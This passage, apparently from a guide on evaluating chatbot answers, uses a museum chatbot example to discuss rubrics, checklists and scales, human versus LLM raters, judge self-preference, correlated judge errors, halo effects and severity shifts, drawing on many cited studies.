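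Yes/no items suit some judgements better than others. In *Autorubric* (2026), LLM judges marked research reports against yes/no items and disagreed on 28% of the items that called for critical analysis, but on only 14–15% of those about listing things or going into depth. "States the closing time" works well as a yes/no item, while "Explains clearly whether membership is worth it" is better rated on a five-level scale.

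A checklist doesn't always make a judge more accurate. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, gave eight language models six kinds of machine-written checklist. When the models chose the better of two answers, six of the eight did worst with no checklist. When they scored one answer from 1 to 5, the benefit was inconsistent, and no kind of checklist was best for every model. The human scores used for comparison were not very reliable either, with a correlation between raters of only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones.

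A rater can also give credit for good features and deduct points for faults. Sharma and colleagues gave each item a weight from −5 to 5 and calculated

score = (points for items met − points for faults found) ÷ all the points available

Suppose the museum gives 5 points each for the opening and closing times, 4 for the charge, and 3 each for the entrance and the parking, and deducts 5 for an invented claim. An answer that gets the first four facts right but makes up a car park scores (17 − 5) ÷ 20, or 0.6. An answer that leaves out the closing time and the entrance, and invents nothing, scores 12 ÷ 20, which is also 0.6. The developer can't tell from the score which answer contains the invented claim. It's safer to count the credits under informativeness and the deductions under correctness and hallucination.

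Scores based only on deductions handle omissions poorly. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) had experts mark the faulty passages in long answers by people and by GPT-4, then scored factual accuracy, relevance and completeness as 1 minus the share of faulty sentences. The marks show a developer exactly where a false statement is. But a missing fact has no sentence of its own, so the rater has to mark a nearby one. A one-sentence museum answer that leaves out the closing time would get 0 for completeness, while an answer that spreads the same facts over four sentences would get 0.75 if the rater marked one of them.

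### General criteria and criteria for each question

A rater can apply the five general criteria to any answer, whereas a question-specific criterion, such as "says that the museum closes at 16:00", fits only one question.

*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tested how well language models could tell good medical answers from bad ones with different criteria. The models had either no criteria, five general ones such as accuracy and completeness, 37 more detailed ones shared by many questions, or criteria that physicians had written for the particular question. They were most accurate with the question-specific criteria. With the coarser criteria, they often answered "yes" for both answers, which left a tie.

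The test somewhat favored specific criteria. Physicians wrote the good answers, and a language model produced the bad ones by following criteria for other, randomly chosen questions. These bad answers were likely to miss facts that the right criteria require. Real chatbots make subtler mistakes, so specific criteria might have a smaller advantage when used to rate their answers.

The main drawback is the time it takes. Sharma and colleagues used more than 2,800 hours of human work to build a test with 101 requests and 2,593 criteria, which is about 28 hours per request or an hour per criterion. That total includes writing the requests, and three people worked in turn on each request. Their requests call for long research reports, so listing the five facts that answer a question about Sunday visits would take far less time.

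Having a language model write the criteria is cheaper but less reliable. Dhole and Agichtein found that the criteria a model wrote without examples matched physicians' criteria poorly, and that showing it the physicians' criteria for similar questions helped. Malaquias Junior's team had to discard more than a third of the machine-written items in Prosa. Language models can also spoil good criteria by rewriting them. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand the experts' wording, agreement between judges and people fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. Adding a few short examples to the original wording raised agreement by 1 to 3 points.

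The choice of model to write a test's questions and criteria can affect which model scores highest. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote both for DRBench Pro, and Claude Opus 5 came first. When Huang and colleagues rebuilt ten cases with Kimi K2.6, a model from another company, Claude Opus 5 still led, but its margin over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. With only ten cases, this could be due to chance, but a developer comparing several models would be wise not to use one of them to write the test.

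A reasonable compromise is for people to write the criteria and a language model to check them for mistakes. In TRUEBench, Park and colleagues had a model check each list for errors, contradictions, unnecessary criteria and missing requirements from the request. People then fixed the problems it found.

The museum needs question-specific criteria mainly for informativeness. It can judge relevance, correctness and hallucination by asking the same three questions about every claim, because the claims come from the answer. So it could write fact lists for its most common questions first, and reuse them to test each new version of the chatbot. It would have to update the lists whenever the opening hours or prices changed.

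### Clarity as a scale and as a checklist

Informativeness hardly needs a scale. Each called-for fact is already a yes/no item, and turning "four out of five" into a score from 1 to 5 hides which fact is missing. Choosing between a checklist and a scale is harder for clarity. Every level of the scale below describes only how much trouble the answer gives its intended reader. For the museum, that reader is an adult who has never visited and is reading on a phone.

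| Score | What happens when the intended reader reads the answer |
|---|---|
| 5 | They take in every point at the first reading, without effort |
| 4 | They take in every point at the first reading, but something slows them down |
| 3 | They have to reread or search for something, and then understand everything |
| 2 | They find the main answer, but another point stays unclear after a second reading |
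| 1 | They can't find or understand the main answer |

As a checklist, the same criterion might look like this:

- The answer to the question comes before any background.
- No sentence needs a second reading because of its length or word order.
- Every abbreviation and special term is one that the reader will know, or the answer explains it.
- No claim appears twice.
- The reader can tell which day, price or place each detail belongs to.

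The reply "Sun 10–16, free, P at rear" fails only the item about abbreviations, so it passes four out of five. A clear answer that gives the closing time twice also passes four out of five. On the scale, the repetition lowers the second answer's rating by one point at most, but a visitor who never works out that "P" means parking would give the first answer a 2.

A developer can use the checklist to see what to fix and the scale to see how much it matters. Raters can complete both with little extra work by scoring clarity from 1 to 5 and, for any score below 5, ticking the checklist item that caused the problem.

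## Choosing the raters: experts, lay readers and language models

To score the clarity of a museum chatbot's answers, a rater has to read them as a visitor would, which is hard for museum staff who already know where everything is. But staff are better placed to score correctness, because most visitors don't know the current opening hours and prices. An evaluator can therefore get more accurate scores by having visitors rate clarity and staff rate correctness. LLM judges can do some of the rating, but different LLM judges often make the same mistakes.

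### What experts notice

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history. The experts read pairs of answers to questions from Reddit, chose the better one and explained why. A person wrote at least one answer in each pair, and GPT-3, now obsolete, wrote some of the others. The experts made 260 judgements and reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question.

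The researchers then compared the experts' reasons with those of crowdworkers who had judged answers from WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that searched the web. They noted the qualities mentioned in 50 explanations from each group. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowdworkers 20 times. Experts based their choice on completeness 12 times and crowdworkers six times. Crowdworkers were more likely to choose an answer for its conciseness or specific detail, which they could judge without knowing the subject. Both groups most often chose an answer because it was easy to understand.

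These counts probably overstate the difference. The two groups judged different questions, and the experts' form asked them directly about factual errors and unanswered parts of the question. The experts also wrote an average of 174 words, compared with 46 for the other group.

SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, allows a fairer comparison because experts and crowdworkers rated the same texts. According to *Rating Roulette* (2025), the experts agreed well with one another on consistency, or whether the article supports the summary (alpha 0.798), but much less on relevance (0.398). The crowdworkers agreed moderately with one another on every criterion (0.48 to 0.51), but their agreement with the experts never rose above 0.247. So lay raters can agree with one another without measuring what the evaluator wants to know. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*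 (2026) adds that the experts' ratings separated the systems that wrote the summaries, while the crowdworkers' ratings varied mainly with the article, possibly because some of them were rating the article instead of the summary.

Lay raters sometimes recognize which qualities they can't judge well. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of healthcare chatbots, participants found accuracy hard to rate but felt more confident about clarity, relevance and conciseness. But lay raters may not notice that a confidently worded answer is false, as the experiment with assertive chatbots showed. They are better suited to rating clarity, because the evaluator wants to know whether lay readers struggle with an answer.

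### Disputes over facts and disputes over priorities

Experts don't always agree either. Xu and colleagues measured how often experts in the same field chose the same answer, using Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance. Kappa was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history. If experts choose each of the two answers about half the time, a kappa of 0.50 means that two experts make the same choice 75% of the time.

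One physics question was how a loudspeaker can produce several frequencies at once. Answer B compared sound to waves meeting in the ocean. One expert rejected it because ocean waves are transverse and sound waves are longitudinal, meaning the air moves back and forth along the direction of travel. The other expert chose it because the comparison made the explanation easier to understand.

Suppose the two experts had scored correctness and clarity separately and agreed on both. The last two columns show the weighted average of those scores for an expert who cares more about correctness and for one who cares more about clarity.

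| Answer | Correctness | Clarity | 60% correctness, 40% clarity | 40% correctness, 60% clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

The experts would agree about both qualities and still prefer different answers. Asking more physicists wouldn't settle this, because the experts disagree about priorities. Whoever runs the chatbot has to decide which quality matters more to its readers.

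Suppose the second expert had given B a 5 for correctness. The experts would disagree about the physics, or about whether a simplified comparison counts as an error. The evaluator could check the physics in a textbook, or write a rule for scoring simplified comparisons. With only overall preferences, the evaluator couldn't tell which kind of dispute it was.

Raters can still disagree when they score each criterion separately, as the HealthBench physicians' verdicts showed. But the evaluator at least knows which criterion to discuss with them.

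### What each rater should see

WebGPT's crowdworkers generally judged accuracy by checking whether the documents they were shown supported a statement. Xu and colleagues point out that this let them check only part of an answer. The method also measures support rather than truth. To score correctness, raters need current information from outside the chatbot. To score hallucination, they also need the passages the chatbot retrieved, to tell an invented claim from a copied one.

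To rate informativeness, raters need a list of the facts the question calls for. Someone who knows the subject should write the list before seeing any answers, because a fluent answer can make its own selection of facts look complete. Checking an answer against the list takes much less expertise than writing it.

Clarity raters should see only the question and the answer. A rater who has just read the museum's visitor information will guess more easily than a visitor would that "P at rear" means parking. No rater should know which version of the chatbot wrote an answer or how other raters scored it.

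### How closely LLM judges match people

How well an LLM judge agrees with human ratings depends on who the raters are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* reports that on SummEval, one judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. A judge 64 times as large didn't close the gap. A panel of three experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, so the low correlation with crowdworkers was not due to a flaw in the judge.

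*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two LLM judges agreed with the experts far more closely than the crowdworkers did on coherence, consistency and relevance. But on fluency, both the judges and the crowdworkers had negative agreement with the experts. Fluency is part of clarity, so this is a reason not to leave clarity ratings to an LLM judge.

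Stronger LLM judges can agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several LLM judges scored 72 research ideas on six qualities. GPT-6 Astra's scores had an average correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, while the experts' correlation with one another was 0.57. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.43. GPT-6 Astra did about as well as the experts on every quality except soundness, which is the closest of the six to correctness. The healthcare study found a similar weakness in older LLM judges, which tended to overlook missing information and subtle factual errors that people penalised.

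Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran a broader test with 5,003 existing human judgements from seven public benchmarks, which they divided into nine panels, two with yes/no criteria and seven with mostly graded ones. They tested three inexpensive LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and two "decision models" (TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider). A decision model works like a classifier, giving a probability for each permitted answer and writing no explanation.

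The decision models were cheap and often good enough. Jev judged all nine panels for $0.06, while the LLM judges cost between $1.84 and $20.59. Of 27 comparisons between Jev and an LLM judge, Jev was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in four. The other 19 showed no significant difference, but most were too uncertain to show that the two were equally accurate.

On all seven graded panels, Jev and the LLM judges agreed with one another more than with people. The gap was among the widest on HelpSteer2, a panel of chatbot replies. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that treats larger differences between scores as more serious, averaged 0.66 among the judges but 0.31 between them and the human labels. A program that gave fixed scores without reading the replies exactly matched the human labels 60% of the time, more often than Jev or any of the LLM judges.

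To see whether the judges made the same mistakes, Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 errors that Jev was most confident about on each graded panel, 84 in all. The three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors had been unrelated to Jev's. They repeated 86.5% of Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's errors nearly as often as the cheaper ones.

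Some of these errors are debatable. On the six graded panels with several human raters, the raters disagreed with one another about 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. The raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. Even so, an evaluator should gain little confidence when a second judge gives the same verdict.

### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

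In the main test, Rao and Callison-Burch gave the LLM judges one criterion per request, which researchers often recommend to reduce halo effects. They then repeated the test with the whole rubric in a single request.

Accuracy mostly stayed about the same. Only two of the 27 changes were clearly more than chance after correction for the number of comparisons. Both were gains on ELLIPSE, a panel of essays by English learners, where Luna improved by 5.9 points and Gemini by 6.1. Luna was still right only about 20% of the time there, and its accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. There was weaker evidence that Luna lost 5.3 points on long answers to Reddit questions and that Gemini lost 4.5 points on HelpSteer2.

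Individual verdicts changed more than overall accuracy did. When the judges read the whole rubric, they changed 12% to 24% of their verdicts. Some of this was ordinary variation, since sending the same whole-rubric request twice changed 7% to 14% of verdicts. An evaluator comparing two versions of a chatbot should use the same method for both.

Giving the model the whole rubric instead of one criterion at a time cut costs by 19% to 45%, but the saving hardly matters in a small evaluation. Scoring 200 answers on five criteria, one criterion at a time, takes 1,000 judgements. At the rates in this test, that would cost about $0.37 with Luna or $4.12 with Gemini. Long source documents would raise the cost.

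### Judges that favour their own model family

An LLM judge may be too generous to answers that it wrote itself, or that came from a related model. Vague criteria would make this easy to explain, so Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. They looked at outputs that failed a criterion and counted how often each judge wrongly passed them:

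self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes ÷ average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, most of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. The pattern was similar when judges marked the work of other models in their own family.

GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on this test, with 97% of its verdicts right, so a judge can have a very high ratio and still make few mistakes. Difficulty may explain part of the ratio, because a strong model's remaining errors are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared outputs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and 0 in the easiest group. On IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as avoiding commas, the preference was statistically clear for only two of the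 12 judges.

Self-preference can still change a ranking. On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11, while the two Llama judges showed no self-preference. These figures are less certain because the researchers had no correct verdicts to compare with, so they used the majority vote of five models instead. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy.

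Judges favoured their own outputs much more when they chose the better of two than when they marked separate criteria, which supports factored ratings. But marking separate criteria was not clearly better than giving a single score for the share of criteria that an output met.

A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. The simplest precaution is to pick a judge from a model family that has no chatbot in the evaluation.

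### Why several LLM judges are not several opinions

A majority vote improves accuracy when the voters make different mistakes, because the others can outvote whoever is wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how far this holds for nine LLM judges from seven model families. The judges' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with their majority.

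The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

For nine judges, this is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. As the number of judges grows, the result approaches 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6, so even a hundred judges like these would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

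The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other sets of items, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges of the same ability.

Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. A panel made up of the best judge from each family was equivalent to 1.9 independent votes, and the two judges with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, where errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. That panel still beat each of its members, so a panel can help,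 but adding a model from another family helps more than adding a new prompt for the same model.

Kohli's judges are now old, but Rao and Callison-Burch found much the same with current ones. They formed juries that took the median verdict of several judges, and none was reliably more accurate than the best single judge.

People make shared mistakes too, though probably fewer. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. The calculation treats people as interchangeable, which may make them look more independent than they are.

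### A staffing plan for 200 answers

Suppose the museum wants to score 200 answers, each to a different question. It could divide the work like this:

| Job | Who does it | Raters per answer | What they see | What people re-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing the called-for facts | Museum staff | One | The question and current visitor information, but no answers | A second staff member reads every list |
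| Correctness and hallucination | Museum staff, with an LLM judge as a second reader | One person and one judge | The question, the answer, the retrieved passages and current visitor information | A second staff member scores a random 50 answers, plus any on which the first person and the judge disagree |
| Relevance and informativeness | The LLM judge, one criterion at a time | One judge | The question, the answer and the list of facts | Staff score the same 50 answers, plus any that the judge marks as incomplete |
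| Clarity | Adults who have never visited | Three people | Only the question and the answer, on a phone | Staff read any answer whose scores differ by two points or more |

Twelve lay readers could rate clarity by scoring 50 answers each, for a total of 600 ratings, or three per answer. One lay rater per answer would be too few. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated 900 chatbot responses, and a typical rater's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.320. OpenAI's o3, used as an LLM judge, agreed more closely with the crowdworkers' average, at 0.583.

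People score all 200 answers for correctness because missed faults can do the most harm on this criterion and even the strongest model judge fell short of the experts. A second person scores a quarter of the answers because one person's view isn't enough. The EdTalk expert and novice agreed least on correctness. This makes 250 human readings, not counting any extra readings for disagreements with the judge. At three minutes each, they would take 12.5 hours. In a specialist field, they would take 62 to 125 hours at the pace of Xu's experts, and the evaluator should share them among at least four experts.

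The 50 answers must be a random sample. If staff re-checked only the answers that the judge was unsure about, or that two judges disagreed on, they would miss the confident errors that judges tend to share. Even if staff find no mistakes in the judge's scores for the 50, its true error rate could be as high as about 6%. The museum should decide in advance how many mistakes it will accept. If it sets the limit at four and staff find five, they should score relevance and informativeness for all 200 answers themselves.

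A second LLM judge from another model family would cost little and could flag more answers worth reading for staff. If the museum is short of staff, it should drop the human checks on relevance first, because padding harms visitors less than a false or missing fact.

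## Testing whether the five scores are separate and stable

When raters score 200 museum answers on five criteria, the halo effect may cause all five scores for an answer to reflect a single overall impression. Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. If a company updates the model behind an LLM judge between two rounds of rating, an unchanged chatbot may seem to get worse.

### Halo and real correlation

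In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a person influences their ratings of that person's separate qualities. Army officers had rated their men on qualities such as physique, intelligence, leadership and character, and Thorndike found that the ratings correlated too highly and too evenly to be independent judgements.

Scores can be highly correlated without any halo effect, because good answers tend to be good in several ways. Suppose the museum chatbot's search finds the right page for half the questions. Those answers deserve a 5 for both correctness and informativeness, and the rest deserve a 2 for both. Even a perfectly careful rater's scores for the two would have a correlation of 1.

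A second rater helps to tell the two cases apart. Suppose one rater's correctness and clarity scores correlate at 0.8. If that rater's correctness scores correlate just as highly with the second rater's clarity scores, the two qualities probably do go together in these answers. If that correlation is only 0.3, most of the original correlation came from the rater. The check can't detect an impression that both raters share, such as when a confident tone leads both to give higher scores.

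### The HelpSteer ratings

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, made for training language models, are large, public and contain both overall and separate ratings of the same answers. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) has scores from 0 to 4 for helpfulness (the overall rating), correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity on 37,120 answers, with one rater per answer. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) has the same five scores for 21,362 answers, mostly from stronger models, with at least three raters per answer.

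The table shows how each criterion correlated with helpfulness, and the standard deviation of its scores, which measures how widely they were spread.

| Criterion | Correlation, 2023 | Correlation, 2024 | Spread, 2023 | Spread, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.27 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.76 |

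In the 2024 set, correctness and helpfulness shared 89% of their variation. In the 2023 set, correctness alone already predicted helpfulness almost as well as all four criteria together, accounting for 72.7% of its variation compared with 73.0%. Coherence had a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness, so it could add that little only if it largely repeated correctness. These figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 between coherence and correctness.

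Halo could explain this, and a rough calculation gives it some support. In the final 2024 data, raters' agreement was about 0.79 for both correctness and helpfulness. Averaging three raters who agree that well gives scores with a reliability of

3 × 0.79 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.79) ≈ 0.92

Random errors lower a correlation. If raters' errors on correctness were unrelated to their errors on helpfulness, the correlation between the two averages would be at most about 0.92, even if the two qualities were identical. The observed correlation was 0.94, so raters probably made some of the same errors on both. A halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of an answer influences each score, could explain this, but a rater who simply overlooks a false statement will also score the answer too high on both.

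The definitions probably explain more. Under HelpSteer's guidelines, a correct answer must be complete as well as true, and an answer with hallucinated or irrelevant information gets a low correctness score. This score covers every criterion in Abeysinghe and Circi's scheme except clarity, so it was bound to resemble an overall rating.

Raters may also have put substance first on purpose. After scoring each pair of answers, they chose the better one. Their instructions for that choice, printed in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), were to prioritize following the request, then correctness, formatting and clarity. This ranking applied only to the preferences, but raters could have carried it over to the helpfulness scores.

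Wang and colleagues point to a lack of variation in the coherence scores. The average in the 2024 set was 3.64 out of 4, so coherence could seldom separate a helpful answer from an unhelpful one. If the museum's chatbot nearly always wrote clearly, its clarity scores would correlate weakly with everything else for the same reason, which wouldn't mean that visitors don't care about clarity.

The low correlation for verbosity does not show that raters can resist halo. Neither a high nor a low verbosity score is good in itself, so a favourable impression of an answer gives raters no reason to move the score either way. In one example from the guidelines, the one-word answer "No" gets 0 for verbosity and 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence with the same meaning gets 2 and 3. On other questions a short answer would be useless, so the correlation can be near zero even if length matters a great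 deal.

Two highly correlated scores can still differ in useful ways. Wang and colleagues trained a chatbot on the 2023 ratings, then retrained it, leaving out one criterion at a time. Without correctness, its score on MT-Bench fell from 7.54 to 6.92 out of 10. Without helpfulness, its score on TruthfulQA rose from 0.561 to 0.575. The TruthfulQA change is small enough to be noise, but the MT-Bench drop suggests that the helpfulness ratings couldn't replace the correctness ratings, despite a correlation of 0.85.

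Later releases moved towards overall judgements. The 2024 preference data supplemented the five ratings. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time, so the preferences captured differences that a five-level score missed. Wang and colleagues also trained reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer. A model trained on helpfulness alone chose the better answer in 93.0% of test cases, compared with 92.4% for one trained on all five ratings. The researchers add that a single rating is simpler to use because nobody has to weigh five scores that might conflict.

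*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) then released more than 40,000 comparisons, each with a preference and short written reasons instead of attribute scores. According to the guidelines, raters still scored each answer on five criteria before choosing. The earlier result is one possible reason for publishing only the preferences. That choice is reasonable for training a model to pick better answers, but a developer could still use the scores to find out what to fix.

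### Damaging one quality at a time

Nobody controlled which faults the HelpSteer answers contained, so their correlations can't separate halo from faults that occur together. An experiment can. Hu and colleagues took 1,000 good texts, including summaries and paraphrases, and had GPT-4 damage each one in 18 ways, with each alteration aimed at one quality. LLM judges then scored the originals and the damaged copies on 11 criteria. For each alteration and criterion, the researchers calculated

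average fall = mean of (original's score − damaged copy's score)

A judge that distinguishes the criteria should lower the score for the damaged quality and leave unrelated scores unchanged. Forty people checked a sample of the texts to confirm which scores should change. Hosking and colleagues tested people similarly by showing crowdworkers off-topic answers.

Two altered copies of the summary about Josh's tablet illustrate the method. In the original, Brian thinks other brands are better than Apple. One copy contradicts this by saying he thinks Apple is the best brand, and the other leaves out the sentence about Josh calling Brian. The table shows how much GPT-3.5's scores fell on average when texts were altered in these two ways.

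| Criterion | Fall after a conflicting fact | Fall after a deleted sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Non-contradiction | 3.68 | 0.05 |
| Non-hallucination | 3.41 | −0.02 |
| Informativeness | 2.52 | 0.11 |
| Grammar | 2.78 | 0.02 |
| Overall quality | 3.09 | 0.10 |

A conflicting fact lowered GPT-3.5's scores on every criterion. Even the grammar score fell three-quarters as far as the score for non-contradiction, although such a fact doesn't make a sentence ungrammatical. Deleting a sentence barely changed any score, including informativeness, which should have fallen. A table of correlations would not reveal this failure to respond to missing information.

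GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the scores that should fall, but even worse at leaving the others unchanged, especially after errors of grammar or fact. Both models are old, so these results are mainly of historical interest, but the failed remedies are still worth knowing. The judges confused the criteria even though they scored only one per request. More detailed definitions hardly changed GPT-3.5's behaviour, and telling judges to consider only the stated criterion brought slight and unstable improvements.

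### Entangled criteria in newer judges

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, looked for halo in five newer models, including DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. They call halo "criteria entanglement", meaning that a judge with several criteria tends to give similar scores on all of them, even when the text is weaker on some. They had a language model rewrite texts to exploit this tendency, then counted how often the judge's score rose by at least a set amount, for both the rewritten and the unaltered texts.

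In creative writing, the altered texts gained that much 19% to 38% of the time, which was 14 to 26 percentage points more often than the unaltered ones. In role-play dialogues, the difference ranged from 6 points lower to 13 points higher. The role-play judges deducted points for specific faults, while the writing judges gave broad scores on each dimension, and Li and colleagues think this explains the gap. But the tasks and texts also differed. A higher total doesn't show directly that the separate scores moved closer together, and some altered texts may actually have been better.

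In another of their tests, judges that had to consider every criterion at once never found more than about 15 faults in role-play dialogues that contained as many as 20. Judging one criterion at a time removed this limit, but the judges then reported one or two faults even in dialogues that had none. For the museum, a separate request for each criterion might therefore catch more omissions in long answers but also produce some false alarms in good ones. Its staff should include some faultless answers in any test of the judge.

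### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

The most thorough recent test, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), covers halo, severity and model updates. Sunkavalli had 12 language models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen score student essays three times each. Of the 2,377 essays, 977 were Brazilian practice essays for ENEM, the national school-leaving exam, which awards up to 200 points on each of five criteria. The other 1,400 were American essays, which only 11 of the models scored because one had become unavailable. Since these were essays rather than chatbot answers, the methods should carry over to a chatbot better than the exact figures.

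To measure halo, Sunkavalli first had to remove the correlation that comes from good essays being good in several ways. A statistical model predicts each score from how strong the essay is, how severe the judge is and how hard the criterion is. Leaving out a small term for repeated scoring, it is

log(chance of score k ÷ chance of the next lower score) = essay quality − judge severity − criterion difficulty − difficulty of reaching k

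The residual is the difference between the actual and predicted score. If a judge often scores the same essays higher than predicted for both grammar and argument, the residuals correlate. Sunkavalli used their average correlation across criteria as the measure of halo. The average correlations between the five criteria were 0.48 to 0.79 for the judges' raw scores but 0.15 to 0.49 for the residuals, so much of the raw correlation came from the essays.

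Asking for each criterion in its own request roughly halved the halo in a test with six of the cheaper judges and 125 essays. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six judges. Sunkavalli ran this test after the planned ones and calls it exploratory. Lower halo isn't the same as higher accuracy, because a judge that gave random scores would have no halo. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the accuracy of separate and combined requests and found little difference. Separate requests are therefore worth using for a more informative profile, but they won't necessarily make each score more accurate.

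Whether LLM judges show more halo than trained people is still unclear. Sunkavalli first compared the judges' average on the Brazilian essays, 0.26, with trained raters' average on the American ones, 0.15. The judges looked worse, but the essays and criteria were different. When the judges scored the same American essays on the same criteria as the people, the result reversed:

| American essays | Median LLM judge | Two trained raters |
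|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The trained raters' halo figures ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model included only people, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the judges. The model may have caused part of this increase. It estimates an essay's quality from everyone's scores, and with 11 judges and two people, that estimate mostly reflects the judges' scores. A person who likes an essay more than the judges do will therefore seem to have scored it too high on every criterion, which looks like halo. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and warns against comparing halo figures from different studies.

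### Severity that correlation hides

Severity is a rater's steady tendency to score lower or higher than other raters. On the Brazilian essays, which were scored out of 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below them. Their correlations with the human scores were almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.53, so a developer who chose a judge by correlation alone would see no important difference between them.

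The human scores are an imperfect standard because they came from websites that correct practice essays, with no details about the raters. The 219-point gap between the judges doesn't depend on the human scores. Two trained people scored each of the American essays, and their average scores differed by no more than 1% of the scale. The most and least severe judges differed by 15% to 33% on the same essays. A group of 11 will have wider extremes than a group of two, but after allowing for this, Sunkavalli found that the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people's.

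Severity matters most when a score has to pass a fixed mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed under the human scores but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite. Subtracting Nova Lite's average difference from the human scores, estimated from 100 essays, cut this to 10%. Another 16% then passed when they should have failed, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result.

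The correction needs few human scores. The judges' typical error fell from 191 points to 167 after correction with 10 human-scored essays, to 162 with 30 and to 160 with 100. Using more than 10 essays helped little because the remaining error came mainly from disagreements about individual essays. Averaging repeated scores from one judge doesn't resolve these disagreements, because it makes the judge's score steadier without moving it towards the human one.

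A correction for judges' severity may not transfer to a different rating form. When Sunkavalli asked judges to give the same kind of essays one overall score from 0 to 1,000 instead of five scores, their severity shifted by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. A museum that compared last year's overall ratings with this year's total of five scores could mistake the effect of the new form for a change in the chatbot.

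Severity does less harm in a comparison between two chatbots. If one judge takes half a point off every answer, the difference between the chatbots' averages stays the same. But severity isn't always constant. On two of the four sets of American essays, the judges were harsher towards strong essays than weak ones, which shrinks the gap between their scores. On another set, the judges were harsher towards the weak essays.

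### What a model update does to the scores

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Brazilian essays. All five changes were too large to be explained by chance.

| Change of judge | Average change in score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

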